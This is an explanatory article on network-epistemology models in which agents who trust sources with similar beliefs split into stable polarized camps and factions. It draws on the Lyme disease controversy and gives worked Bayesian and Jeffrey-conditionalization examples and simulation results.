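# Agreement-weighted trust and polarization in models of scientific communities

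## What is a network model of a scientific community, and why does it normally reach agreement?

Network epistemology uses mathematics and computer simulation to study how a group's pattern of communication and trust affects its members' beliefs. Its models contain simulated people, called agents, who hold beliefs, gather evidence and share it through a network of links. Economists built the models described below in the 1990s to study how people such as farmers learn from their neighbors' experience, and philosophers of science later used them to study research communities. In the basic version, the group ends in agreement. But it can split permanently if the agents practice agreement-weighted trust, which means giving a source's evidence less weight the further the source's beliefs are from one's own. This can happen even though every agent is honest and sees all the data, which makes the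 models interesting for any field whose experts stay divided for decades, as they have over Lyme disease and the dangers of advanced AI.

### The Lyme disease dispute

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) uses Lyme disease as its case. In the mid-1970s, the rheumatologist Allen Steere identified a new tick-borne illness among people in and around Lyme, Connecticut, who had joint pain, extreme fatigue, headaches and mental fog. The entomologist Willy Burgdorfer then isolated the bacterium responsible. Antibiotics work against it, and a single course often changed a patient's life. But Steere came to think that doctors were using Lyme as a catch-all diagnosis for unexplained symptoms, and that some were prescribing harmful courses of antibiotics to people who did not need them. He argued publicly for stricter diagnosis. This began the "Lyme wars", and by the 1990s Lyme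 patients were sending him death threats.

The dispute is about whether the Lyme infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, and whether long courses help patients. Thousands of patients, and the "Lyme-literate" physicians who treat them, believe both. They point to experiments in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intensive treatment and could reinfect ticks. Most physicians reject both claims. They attribute the lingering symptoms to damage from a past infection, or to other poorly understood conditions such as fibromyalgia, and cite randomized controlled trials in which long-term antibiotics did not help.

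O'Connor and Weatherall are puzzled by how much the opponents have in common. Physicians in both camps treat people with Lyme disease, read the same articles, and seem to want to relieve their patients and find out what is wrong with them. Yet each camp has learned to discount what the other reports, when one would expect their beliefs to converge. *False Beliefs and the Social Structure of Science* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2019), a later and less technical account, describes the accusations. Believers in chronic Lyme say that insurers' money sways the establishment. Establishment physicians say that their opponents exploit vulnerable patients, and have often tried to get those opponents' medical licenses revoked.

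The dispute continues. Guidelines reported on by MDedge, a medical news site, rule out further antibiotics for patients with lasting fatigue, pain or cognitive trouble unless there is evidence of infection or failed treatment. In May 2026 HHS, the US health department, nevertheless announced a collaboration with the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society, and it will offer patients the society's tool for finding clinicians. *RFK Jr.'s New Lyme Plan Is More Conspiracy Than Science* (Cara, 2026) quotes Adam Gaffney, a critical care physician, as calling the department's plan a "love letter to medical pseudoscience".

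Doctors can interpret the same evidence differently. In *The wrong cure*, a CIDRAP op-ed against the same plan, the physician Jake Scott describes a typical patient who arrives with a positive result from a specialty laboratory. The clinician who ordered the test took the result as proof of Lyme disease, but Scott considers it a false alarm because the patient's symptoms had begun years earlier and the test found only antibodies that appear early in an infection.

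The randomized trials favor the establishment, so the two camps are not equally well supported. O'Connor and Weatherall allow that some researchers may have industry funding and that some doctors may be cheating their patients, though they doubt that this is true of most. They ask whether a community could end up this way without any such people in it.

### Credence, peers and polarization

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with credence .6 that a new treatment beats the old one thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it does.

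Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally likely to be right about the question in dispute. Because peerhood depends on reliability, two peers may hold very different credences. Much of the bitterness over Lyme disease arises because each camp refuses to regard the other's members as peers.

"Polarization" is a less precise word. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, says it names a large cluster of different concepts. O'Connor and Weatherall use it much as political commentators do, for subgroups that continue to hold opposed beliefs through extensive debate. "Stable polarization" is a good name for this, because the groups no longer change one another's beliefs.

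O'Connor and Weatherall point out that other writers use "polarization" more narrowly. "Belief polarization" or "attitude polarization" occurs when two people with opposing credences see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own view. Psychologists also speak of "group polarization", when like-minded people talk among themselves and end up with stronger beliefs than any of them started with. A community can show either effect without being stably polarized. Two people who move apart after one study may come together after the next, and a like-minded group that grows more extreme may have no opponents.

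### The two-action problem

The economists Bala and Goyal introduced the baseline model in *Learning from Neighbors* (1996). Zollman adapted it to science in 2007, and O'Connor and Weatherall follow that version closely.

Each agent repeatedly chooses between two actions, such as two treatments for the same disease. Action A is the old treatment, which everyone knows succeeds half the time. Action B is new, and everyone knows that its success rate is either .5 + ε or .5 − ε, where ε is small, but nobody knows which. In fact it is .5 + ε, so B is the better action. Theorists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", because the agents face two levers and want to find out which pays more.

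Every agent starts with a random credence that B is better. A round of the simulation then runs as follows.

1. An agent whose credence is below .5 uses A. Any other agent uses B.
2. Each agent performs the chosen action n times and counts the successes.
3. Each agent sees its own results and those of its neighbors, meaning the agents to whom the network links it.
4. Each agent revises its credence in the light of all those results, and the next round begins.

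Everyone already knows that A works half the time, so only trials of B provide new information. An agent who favors A therefore learns only from neighbors who favor B.

Bala and Goyal simplified their agents in two further ways to keep the mathematics manageable. The agents always take the action that currently looks best and never try the other one just to learn about it. They also learn only from their neighbors' results, not from their neighbors' choices. A real scientist might reasonably treat a respected colleague's ten years of sticking with B as some evidence that B is better.

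How much science looks like this is debatable. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman concedes that two of the assumptions are not harmless: that one option is fully understood, and that the other has only a few possible success rates, which everyone knows in advance. He reports similar conclusions from a model without these assumptions but does not present that model. The closest real parallel he offers is farming in Africa, where growers who know the yield of their usual crop must decide whether to switch to a new seed. Lyme disease fits less closely, because O'Connor and Weatherall stipulate that B is the better action but do not say which treatment it would represent.

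### One update, step by step

The agents revise their credences by Bayes' rule, the standard formula of probability theory for learning from evidence:

P(B is better | result) = P(result | B is better) × P(B is better) / P(result)

O'Connor and Weatherall give an example in which B's success rate is either .6 or .4. An agent with credence .6 in the higher rate tries B ten times and sees seven successes. The chance of exactly seven successes is about .215 if the rate is .6 and about .042 if it is .4. Multiplying each chance by the agent's credence in that rate gives .6 × .215 = .129 and .4 × .042 = .017. The agent's new credence in the higher rate is the first product divided by the sum of the two, .129 / (.129 + .017), or about .88.

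The same step is easier to follow in odds. A credence of .6 means odds of .6 to .4, or 1.5. Each success multiplies the odds by .6/.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Seven successes and three failures make four more successes than failures, so the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁴, about 5.06, to 7.6, which is again a credence of .88.

How much a result changes an agent's credence depends heavily on ε. O'Connor and Weatherall ran simulations with B's success rate as low as .501. At that rate, the same seven successes in ten would raise the agent's credence from .6 to only about .604, because the data would look almost the same under either possibility.

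A neighbor who starts at .3 uses A and hears about the seven successes. In the baseline model, this neighbor treats the reported trials as if they were its own. Its odds rise by the same factor of 5.06, from .43 to 2.17, which takes its credence to about .68. It now favors B and will test B itself in the next round. A second report of seven successes in ten would take the two agents to about .97 and .92. The gap between them would have shrunk from .30 to .20 after the first report and to under .06 after the second.

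When any two agents see the same results, the evidence multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. In this example it stays at 3.5. But once the odds run into the thousands, two agents whose odds differ by a factor of 3.5 have almost the same credence. Agents can therefore start far apart and still come to agree, provided that nobody starts at exactly 0 or 1 and the evidence keeps coming.

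### Why a connected group ends in consensus

Agents in most networks do not all see the same results, but Bala and Goyal proved that they still reach agreement if the society is connected, meaning that a chain of neighbors leads from any member to any other. In a connected society, every agent's expected payoff settles at the same level in the long run. *Learning from Neighbours* (Bala and Goyal, 1998), the published version, calls this outcome "social conformism". If the actions have different payoffs, everyone ends up choosing the same one.

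In the proof, anyone who keeps taking an action eventually learns how well it really works, and so does anyone who can see the results. If Jill can see Ian's results, she cannot do worse than Ian forever, because she would notice and switch to his action. Likewise, anyone who can see Jill's results cannot do worse than Jill forever, and so on along the chain. In a connected society, such chains link everyone to everyone else, so everyone does equally well in the long run.

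The two-action problem can therefore end in only two ways. If an agent keeps testing B indefinitely, the results accumulate in B's favor, and the agent's neighbors start testing it too, followed by their neighbors. If all the agents drop B, no new evidence arrives and their beliefs stop changing. A lasting split would require one agent to keep testing B while a neighbor sees the successes accumulate yet stays with A. Bayes' rule does not allow this as long as the neighbor takes the reports at face value.

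Zollman's simulations support this. He ran each network 10,000 times, stopping a run when every agent had chosen A or every agent had a credence above .9999 that B was better. Every population reached one of these states. Consensus on A is a weaker kind of agreement, because the agents all choose the same action but their credences that B is better can be anywhere below .5.

### Why the consensus is sometimes false

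Test results can mislead by chance. If B succeeds 60 percent of the time, a batch of ten trials will show more failures than successes about one time in six. An agent whose confidence in B is .6 and who sees four successes in ten drops to .4 and abandons B. If no neighbor is still testing B, that agent will never discover the mistake.

Zollman gives an example with four medical researchers whose credences that a new treatment is better are .33, .49, .51 and .66. The two optimists test it. The treatment is in fact better, but each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has probability .4 if the treatment is better and .6 if it is worse. The chance of two such results is therefore .4 × .4, or .16. After they share their results, the four credences fall to about .18, .30, .32 and .46. All four are now below .5, so nobody will test the treatment again, and a better therapy is lost. If the most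 optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her credence would have fallen only to about .56, and she would have run another trial.

Bala and Goyal point out that any finite group faces this risk, because a long enough run of failures would discourage even its most optimistic member, and there is always some chance that all the members suffer such a run together. An infinite group can also face it. In their example, each agent in an infinite line sees the two agents alongside and a "Royal Family" of five whom everybody watches. All the agents begin mildly in favor of B. If the five royals all fail at their first attempt, the bad news outweighs anything an agent can have learned locally, and the whole society gives up B for good. With a success rate of .6, this happens about once in a hundred times. If agents saw only their neighbors, the society would learn the truth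 with certainty.

Something similar may have happened in medicine. O'Connor and Weatherall describe how some researchers in the early twentieth century blamed stomach ulcers on bacteria and others blamed acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer took biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. His finding was wrong, but it led a generation of researchers to favor the acid theory. About thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the bacterial theory, and Marshall drank a dish of the bacteria to demonstrate it. They won the Nobel Prize in 2005.

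These cases suggest that a group can communicate too much, and Zollman found this in his simulations. Agents arranged in a ring, each seeing only two neighbors, reached the truth more often than agents who all saw one another, though they took far longer. In a sparse network, a misleading result reaches only a few agents at first, while the others keep testing. However, O'Connor and Weatherall note that the advantage disappears for many settings of the model, although it never seems to reverse.

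### Why everyone sees everything

In a complete network, every agent is linked to every other. O'Connor and Weatherall use only complete networks, with 2 to 20 agents, even though these were the networks most prone to false consensus in Zollman's simulations. They have a good reason: in a complete network, every agent receives every result in the round that produces it, so unequal access to information cannot explain a split. If the agents were in two loosely linked clusters, a long disagreement could arise because each cluster had seen different data.

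The agents are also alike in every other relevant respect, so they start out as peers. Their starting credences come from the same random draw, they run the same number of trials with the same chances of success, and they report honestly. When they take each other's reports at face value, every run ends in consensus, usually on B and occasionally on A. O'Connor and Weatherall then change only how far an agent believes a colleague's data.

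## How does trusting people who agree with you split a community?

When the agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model place more trust in those who agree with them, many communities no longer reach consensus. Instead, one group becomes almost certain that B is better, and another stops updating its beliefs on that group's evidence.

### Updating on a report one does not fully believe

Bayes' rule is meant for evidence that one is certain of. If Ian tells Jill that seven of his ten patients recovered on B, and Jill suspects that he ran the trial badly, she needs a different rule. O'Connor and Weatherall use Jeffrey conditionalization, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised for evidence that one is not certain is real:

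new P(H) = P(H | E) × P′(E) + P(H | not E) × P′(not E)

Here H is the hypothesis that B is better, and E is the result Ian reports. P(H | E) is the credence in H that Jill would reach by Bayes' rule if she fully believed the report, and P(H | not E) is the credence she would reach if she learned that the result had not occurred. P′(E) is the probability she gives E after hearing Ian. Her new credence in H is the average of P(H | E) and P(H | not E), weighted by how likely she thinks it is that E did or did not occur.

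Suppose B's success rate is either .6 or .4, and Jill gives the higher rate a probability of .3. Learning that B succeeded seven times in ten would raise that probability to .68. Learning only that the count was not seven would lower it to .26, because that rules out a result that would have favored B. If Ian reports seven successes and Jill thinks his report is equally likely to be right or wrong, she ends up halfway between, at .47.

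Jeffrey's rule provides no way to calculate P′(E), a gap the philosopher Timothy Williamson pointed out. *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), which reruns O'Connor and Weatherall's model, describes their trust formula as a way to fill this gap.

### From distance to distrust

The formula for agents who ignore people they distrust is:

P′(E) = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E))

The belief distance d is the gap between Jill's credence and Ian's. P(E) is the probability Jill gave to the result before Ian reported it. The mistrust multiplier m sets how fast trust falls as the distance grows, and "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

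When two agents agree exactly, d is 0 and P′(E) is 1, so each treats the other's report as certain. An agent is always at distance 0 from itself and therefore never doubts its own results. Once m × d reaches 1, P′(E) equals P(E), so Ian's report does not change Jill's view of what happened in his trial. If m is 2, this happens once their credences are .5 apart.

The factor 1 − P(E) lets Jill ignore Ian's report when she distrusts him completely. Before he reports anything, she gives exactly seven successes in ten a probability of about .09. If complete distrust took P′(E) down to 0, she would be concluding from his report that he definitely did not get seven. To ignore the report, she has to stay at .09. In their follow-up paper, *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) add that a result Jill already thought very probable should not become highly unlikely just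 because someone shared it.

Jill cannot observe Ian's reliability directly. Her own beliefs are her clearest guide to it, so if his beliefs are far from hers, she supposes that he is less reliable. O'Connor and Weatherall call this justifiable but do not claim that it is fully rational, which is a separate dispute. They also distinguish it from confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence that suits what one already thinks. Jill judges evidence by its source, whichever side it favors, so she would discount bad news about B from Ian just as heavily as good news.

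### A simpler form of the rule

The formulas become much easier to use if w stands for min(1, m × d). This is the discount, the share of a report's effect that the listener throws away. The trust formula then gives:

P′(E) = (1 − w) + w × P(E)

P′(not E) = w × P(not E)

Putting these into Jeffrey's rule and collecting the terms that contain w gives:

new P(H) = (1 − w) × P(H | E) + w × [P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)]

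By the law of total probability, the expression in square brackets is just P(H), Jill's credence before she heard the report. So:

new P(H) = (1 − w) × P(H | E) + w × P(H)

Jill's new credence is a weighted average of her old credence and the full Bayesian result. With a discount of .6, her credence moves 40 percent as far as it would if she fully trusted the source.

Zack Davis's *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* (2020) uses the same rule, though Davis thought he had changed it. He rebuilt the follow-up model in Python because he could not find its code. He did not see why the trust formula needed P(E), so he programmed the simple mix instead and said he doubted the change affected the main lesson. The two rules are identical as long as the discount cannot exceed 1. Davis read w as the probability that the report is made up and should therefore have no effect.

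### One good result and two skeptical listeners

Let m be 2, and let Ian start at .6, Jill at .3 and a third agent, Karl, at .2. Only Ian thinks B is better, so only he tests it. He gets seven successes in ten trials.

| | Starting credence | Distance from Ian | Discount | Credence with full trust | New credence | New distance from Ian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ian | .60 | 0 | 0 | .88 | .88 | 0 |
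| Jill | .30 | .30 | .60 | .68 | .45 | .43 |
| Karl | .20 | .40 | .80 | .56 | .27 | .61 |

Jill's new credence is .4 × .685 + .6 × .3, or about .45. Karl's is .2 × .559 + .8 × .2, or about .27. O'Connor and Weatherall use Ian's and Jill's numbers to show how a gap in belief and a gap in trust can widen each other. The result moved all three agents toward the truth, but it moved Ian furthest because he alone gave it full weight. The distance between Ian and Jill would have shrunk to .20 if Jill had fully trusted the result, but it grew to .43, and she will discount his next report by 86 percent.

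Jill still gives Ian's results a little weight. If he gets another seven successes in ten, her confidence in B rises from .454 to .503, which is enough for her to try B herself. She trusts her own results completely, and they will probably convince her that B is better.

Karl's belief is more than 0.5 away from Ian's, so Ian's next report won't change it. Karl also can't get the same kind of evidence himself, because he only runs trials of A.

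Karl is not certain to stay cut off, because Ian could lose confidence and come back into range. Ian's credence would have to fall below about .77, which would take four or fewer successes in his next ten trials. The chance of that is about one in six. With exactly four, Ian would be so barely within range that Karl would still discount his next report by more than 99.9 percent. Ian's return becomes less likely as his evidence builds up. Once his credence has passed .99, the chance that his own results will ever bring him back within Karl's range is at most about 1 in 29.

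A starting credence of about .26 separates agents who end up like Jill from those who end up like Karl. Stronger evidence would not have changed Karl's outcome, because he discounts four-fifths of the effect of anything Ian reports in that round. Even a result that proved B better beyond all doubt would raise Karl's credence only to .36, while raising Ian's to 1.

### The same data can move two agents apart

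Karl began as a skeptic, but an agent who starts out favoring the better option can also turn away from it. O'Connor and Weatherall describe a round in which an agent at .55 gets misleading results by chance that favor A, while an agent at .9 gets results that favor B. Both agents see both sets of data.

Suppose the first agent gets four successes in ten trials and the second gets seven. Together, the 20 trials favor B, so two fully trusting agents would both become more confident, moving to .73 and .95. The gap between them would shrink from .35 to .22.

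Now let m be 2. If each agent takes in its own results first and discounts the other's by the distance at the start of the round, the discount is .7. The first agent gives full weight to its own mildly unlucky results and less than a third to the second agent's encouraging ones. In a single round, its credence falls from .55 to .47, while the second agent's rises from .90 to .97. The first agent will now switch to A, and because the two are .504 apart, it will also ignore the second agent's results.

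### What makes a split permanent

A split lasts only if reports from beyond some distance have no positive effect on the listener. In the formula, P′(E) must fall to P(E), or the discount must reach 1. If every report has even a small positive effect, the believers' results will slowly raise the skeptics' confidence in B, because B is better and its results favor it on average.

This is why m has to be greater than 1. In the lecture slides *Polarization and Factionalization*, Weatherall adds that m determines how low the skeptics' credence must be for the split to be stable. The table shows this threshold when the believers' credence has reached .99.

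| m | Distance at which agents stop listening | Skeptics who ignore a believer at .99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, which no two agents reach | None |
| 1.1 | .91 | Those at .08 or below |
| 1.5 | .67 | Those at .32 or below |
| 2 | .50 | Those at .49 or below |
| 3 | .33 | Everyone below .5 |

When m is 1, the discount is the distance between the two agents' credences, and it never reaches 1 because no credence is exactly 0 or 1. A skeptic at .01 who hears from a believer at .99 discards 98 percent of the report's effect. Seven successes in ten would move a trusting listener from .01 to .049, but they move this skeptic only to .0108. Each step toward the believer makes the next report count for a little more, so the feedback that drove Ian and Karl apart now brings the skeptic closer to the believer.

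Such a community can go through transient polarization, with some agents above .99 and others still below .5, but it always ends in consensus. Reaching consensus takes longer than it does with full trust. In O'Connor and Weatherall's runs with six agents and a success rate of .55 for B, it took two to three times as long on average when m was 1.

The reruns in *Ignorance in Social Networks* show a similar delay, and sometimes a longer one. With 16 agents, 16 trials each per round and a success rate of .501, the communities that reached the truth took an average of 5,121 rounds under full trust and 14,649 with m at 1. Across eight combinations of settings, the delay slowed communities by a factor of about 2.4 to 4.2. This could matter a great deal when a decision is urgent, as in the paper's example of climate change.

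The same reruns included two other discounts that also never reach 1. With the gentler one, the square of the distance, true consensus took 1.2 to 1.9 times as long as under full trust. With the harsher one, the square root, it took roughly 4 to 9 times as long in all but one setting, where the mean was 9,962 rounds compared with 14 under full trust. The paper does not explain this exception, but a few extremely long runs may have raised the average.

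O'Connor and Weatherall admit that their straight-line formula is arbitrary, so they also tried versions in which P′(E) fell with distance along an exponential curve or an S-shaped logistic curve. The results were similar as long as P′(E) dropped to P(E) or below at some distance. They also considered having Jill estimate how often Ian would report a result that had occurred and how often he would report one that had not, and then apply Bayes' rule to his report. They decided against it because it would require many arbitrary choices and would produce a formula with the same main features.

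In practice, a permanent split can be hard to distinguish from a very long one. O'Connor and Weatherall mention a logistic curve that approaches P(E) without reaching it. Polarization is not stable under that rule, but if m is 20 in the formula and two agents are .98 apart, a report from one has less than one ten-thousandth of its full effect on the other. The community would eventually agree, but perhaps not within any period an observer would care about.

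### What the simulations found

On their complete networks of 2 to 20 agents, O'Connor and Weatherall varied B's success rate from .501 to .8, the number of trials per agent per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3. They ran each combination 1,000 times.

A run could end in three ways. In true consensus, every agent had a credence above .99 that B was better, and in false consensus, every agent was below .5. In a polarized outcome, some agents were above .99, and the rest were at or below .5 and too far from the first group to be affected by it.

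Across all the settings, about 50 percent of runs ended in polarization, 40 percent in true consensus and 10 percent in false consensus. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these averages too seriously, because they depend on which settings one includes. They do claim that the trust rule "dependably generates stable polarization".

*Ignorance in Social Networks* qualifies even that claim. The averages include runs with m at 1 or below, where lasting polarization is impossible, and O'Connor and Weatherall do not report the other runs separately. The polarization rate among communities that could polarize must therefore have been higher than 50 percent. If a third of the runs had m at 1 or below, for instance, it would have been 75 percent. The reruns also confirmed that communities with m above 1 were more likely to remain ignorant of the truth in the long run than those in Zollman's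 original model.

Polarization becomes more common as m rises. When m is 3, the top of the range, agents ignore anyone whose credence is more than a third away from their own. Only agents with credences of .5 or above test B, so an agent who starts below about .17 ignores every tester from the first round and uses A forever. Starting credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each agent has a one in six chance of starting this low. Fewer than 3 percent of 20-agent communities have no such agent, and only those communities can reach true consensus, however good B is.

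Larger communities polarize slightly more often because they are more likely to include at least one member who will stably disagree with the rest. When trust is low (m = 3), the chance that at least one member starts out beyond the others' influence is 31 percent in a group of two and 97 percent in a group of 20, so size should have more than a slight effect at this level of trust.

Strong evidence reduces polarization but doesn't always prevent it. When B's success rate is much higher than A's, results push credences up faster, and O'Connor and Weatherall found less polarization. In the earlier example, a conclusive result would have raised Jill's credence from .3 to .58, and she would have started testing B at once. Karl still would not have. In the simulations, low enough trust produced polarization in almost all cases, even when B was obviously better.

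One objection to these figures is that a single holdout among 20 agents counts as polarization. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge this but say that any minimum size for a camp would be arbitrary. In their follow-up, they argue that a small camp can still matter. Vaccine skeptics, for example, are a minority in many places but can seriously endanger public health.

The wrong camp also grows as m rises. When trust falls off slowly with disagreement, the testers bring most of the community to the truth and only a few skeptics remain, but when it falls off quickly, people who start out doubtful tend to stay doubtful. In the follow-up, where agents face two questions at once, the average share of the population in the wrong camp approached half as m increased. False consensus did not become much more common, so accuracy fell mostly because the wrong camp grew.

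Both camps distrust each other, but only the skeptics' distrust does damage. The believers lose nothing by ignoring people who use A, because trials of A provide no information about B. But the skeptics are ignoring the only people who could correct them, so in this model the camp that is cut off from the evidence is always the one that is wrong. This follows from the assumption that A is fully understood, and it would be rash to apply it to a real dispute such as the one over Lyme disease, where both sides produce studies.

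### When distrust pushes people the other way

So far, the worst that can happen to a report is that the listener ignores it. O'Connor and Weatherall also tested anti-updating, in which an agent moves away from what a distrusted source's evidence supports. They compare it to a study in which conservatives became more skeptical about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus. The formula is almost the same, except that m × d can now go above 1:

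P′(E) = max(1 − m × d × (1 − P(E)), 0)

The "max" only keeps the probability from going negative. The two versions behave identically up to m × d = 1. Beyond that, Jill thinks the result less likely than she did before Ian reported it. In the simple form of the rule, the discount is greater than 1, so the full Bayesian result gets a negative weight and her credence moves in the opposite direction. This continues until P′(E) reaches 0, when she is certain that the reported result did not occur and her new credence is P(H | not E).

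After the first round, Karl's credence in B is .27 and Ian's is .88, so m × d is 1.22. Suppose Ian again reports seven successes in ten. If Karl ignored people he distrusts, he would stay at .27. With anti-updating, his distrust of Ian reduces P′(E) to 0, and his credence drops to .23. If Ian had instead reported only four successes, which is evidence against B, Karl's credence would have risen to .30.

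Because B is better, believers report more evidence for it than against it, and over time these reports lower the credence of anti-updating skeptics. Those skeptics end up below .01 and become less and less likely to change their minds. Skeptics who only ignore the believers settle at various credences below .5.

Anti-updating made polarization slightly more common in O'Connor and Weatherall's simulations, and it usually left more agents with the false belief. The additional false believers come from agents with intermediate beliefs. A mild skeptic that ignores the most confident believers may still be gradually persuaded by encouraging results from moderates it trusts. With anti-updating, it also reacts against every success the most confident believers report, which can outweigh what it learns from the moderates. In a few cases, mostly in small communities where chance plays a larger part,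 the group did slightly better with anti-updating than without it.

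## Why do disagreements on separate questions line up?

In the United States, people who reject climate science also tend to think that widespread gun ownership poses little risk and that legal marijuana would be too dangerous. A libertarian dislike of regulation could explain the first two views, but not the third. Weatherall and O'Connor extended their model and found that agreement-weighted trust could bundle such beliefs together without ideology. Even though nothing connects the questions, their agents form epistemic factions, groups that each share a set of beliefs on several questions and distrust people who hold other sets.

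### Distance across several questions

Each agent now faces two separate choices between an old action and a new one, and has a credence about each. It makes both choices in every round and shares both sets of results. The trust formula stays the same, but the belief distance d now covers both questions:

d = √(gap on question 1² + gap on question 2²)

Disagreement between two agents is the straight-line distance between their points on a square, where each agent's two credences are the coordinates. Agents trust each other less as this distance grows. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this to a vaccine skeptic who, when judging homeopathy, puts more trust in other vaccine skeptics than in people who think vaccines are safe.

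Suppose m is 1.5. Lena's credence that the new action is better is .8 on the first question and .3 on the second, while Max's credences are .2 and .7. Lena therefore tests the new action on the first question and Max tests it on the second, so each gathers evidence the other could learn from.

| What trust depends on | Distance | m × d | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question only | .60 | .90 | Max gives Lena's results 10 percent of their full effect |
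| Second question only | .40 | .60 | Lena gives Max's results 40 percent of their full effect |
| Both questions together | .72 | 1.08 | Each ignores the other on both questions |

If Max and Lena each report seven successes in ten trials, and the success rate is either .6 or .4 as before, then with separate trust Max would move from .20 to .24 on the first question and Lena from .30 to .45 on the second. With combined trust, neither moves. Lena loses more, because her disagreement with Max about the first question keeps her from learning from useful evidence about the second.

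Beliefs on the two questions also become correlated when agents base trust on their combined distance across both. When m is 1.5, agents learn from anyone less than .67 away. Two agents who agree exactly on the first question can be almost .67 apart on the second and still learn from each other. If they are .6 apart on the first question, they stop learning from each other once they are .29 apart on the second. Agents therefore learn about the second question mainly from those who share their view of the first.

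Each added question is another on which agents' credences can be far apart. The last column of this table shows the chance that an agent with random starting credences is close enough to learn from someone almost certain of the truth on every question.

| Questions | Greatest possible distance | Lasting splits require m above | Chance of being within reach when m is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
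| 2 | 1.41 | .71 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.73 | .58 | 16% |

These effects depend on people adding the gaps together. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that people might instead judge a source by the belief they have most in common. Lena and Max would then go by their smaller gap and listen to each other on both questions. Under that rule, more questions would give people more chances to find a belief they share.

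### How to measure alignment

At the end of a run, Weatherall and O'Connor score each agent 1 for a true belief and 0 for a false one on each question. They then calculate the Pearson correlation coefficient, r, between the two lists of scores. If three of six agents are right about both questions and three are wrong about both, r is 1. If three are right only about the first question and three only about the second, r is −1. In both cases the community has split into two groups that disagree on both questions, so Weatherall and O'Connor average the absolute value of r over the runs. They ran each combination of settings 1,024 times.

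Some alignment arises by chance, especially in small groups. If six agents split evenly on each of two unrelated questions, the average size of r is .4. With 20 agents it is about .17. Weatherall and O'Connor therefore compare each result with the average from baseline runs, which use the same settings but have agents judge trust one question at a time.

Correlation was higher than the baseline across the settings tested. The results are not quite comparable, though, because communities that base trust on two questions together can start to split at a lower m than those in the baseline runs.

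### A new question in a divided community

In the simplest version, half the agents are already certain of the truth about the first question, the other half are certain of the opposite, and none of them can change their minds. They then begin to form beliefs about a second question. Weatherall and O'Connor's example is a public that is divided over vaccines and starts to consider genetically modified crops.

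Splits over the new question became much more common as m rose, and they tended to follow the existing division between the camps. Agents in opposite camps are always at least 1 apart, so they ignore each other when m is 1. Agents in the same camp differ only on the new question, so they are less than 1 apart and always listen to each other a little. If agents ignore distrusted reports, each camp must end in agreement, so any split over the new question must run exactly between the camps.

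Starting beliefs alone can cause such a split. In a community of six, each camp has three members, and the chance that all three start out doubting the new action is one in eight. The chance that this happens in exactly one camp is about 22 percent. That camp will never test the new action and will ignore the other camp's results.

When m is above 1, members of the same camp can also stop listening to one another. The community then tends to split into four groups, one for each combination of answers, and the correlation drops. Weatherall and O'Connor also saw this drop in runs with anti-updating.

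The first belief never changes, so it could represent something other than a belief. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest a social identity, such as political party or race, that affects whom people trust. The identity does not favor either answer to the new question, and which group ends up with which answer varies from run to run.

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019) describes a similar pattern in real people. In two experiments with 4,581 participants, separate groups, or "worlds", formed their opinions independently. Republicans and Democrats differed much more when participants could influence one another, but the side each party took varied between worlds. This supports the idea that a party's combination of positions can be partly accidental, although the experiments tested how opinions spread, not how people weigh evidence from those they distrust.

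### Beliefs that form together

Weatherall and O'Connor also ran communities that started with random credences on both questions. When m was low, most communities reached the truth on both, and a few settled on the truth about one and a falsehood about the other. As m rose, some communities split on one question, and eventually almost all split on both. They did so more often than communities that judged trust separately on each question, because combined distances are larger. Since no one starts in a faction, the factions come entirely from the trust rule.

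The correlation was strongest at intermediate values of m. When m is low, agents reach consensus, so there are no opposed beliefs to line up. When m is high, agents listen only to those very close to them, so many stay near their starting positions. Those positions were drawn independently for each question, so groups form in all four corners of the map. At intermediate values, agents listen widely enough to form a few large groups but not to merge into one.

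There may still be factions when r is low at high m, because r works well as a measure for two opposed camps but poorly for more. Four equal groups, one in each corner, would give an r of exactly 0, even though each would hold its own combination of beliefs and distrust the other three.

With three questions, Weatherall and O'Connor calculated r for each pair of questions and averaged the absolute values. The average correlation again exceeded the baseline and peaked at intermediate values of m. The margin was usually smaller than with two questions, though the effect was still large at some values of m. Three questions allow eight combinations of beliefs, so agents have more ways to divide.

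True beliefs became rarer as m rose in all three versions, with one small exception. As in the single-question model, agents with false beliefs ignore the people testing the better action. With combined trust, they may also ignore a tester whose view of that action is close to their own, because the two disagree about something else. The exception occurred in the community that began divided, where true beliefs about the new question became slightly more common as m rose from 0 to .71. All the agents still reached consensus in that range, but they learned more slowly, which probably kept them from giving up too soon after a few bad results, as in Zollman's ring networks.

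### Davis's replication

Zack Davis's *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* simulates the process with 200 agents and three questions. The better action succeeded 51 percent of the time, each agent ran 50 trials per round, and m was 2. After 20 rounds, some agents had reached the truth on all three questions, and the rest had settled into groups that were each wrong about at least one. Some agents lay along straight lines on a three-dimensional plot of beliefs because they were converging on the truth about two questions while their beliefs about the third stayed the same.

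Davis's discount rule still matches Weatherall and O'Connor's rule without anti-updating, because combining several questions changes only the distance. Max's separate-trust update provides a check. Before Lena reports seven successes in ten, he gives that result a probability of .077. With a discount of .9, the original formula raises this to .169. Jeffrey's rule then averages .559, his credence if the report is true, and .170, his credence if it is false:

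.169 × .559 + .831 × .170 = .236

Davis's rule mixes the full Bayesian result with Max's old credence:

.1 × .559 + .9 × .2 = .236

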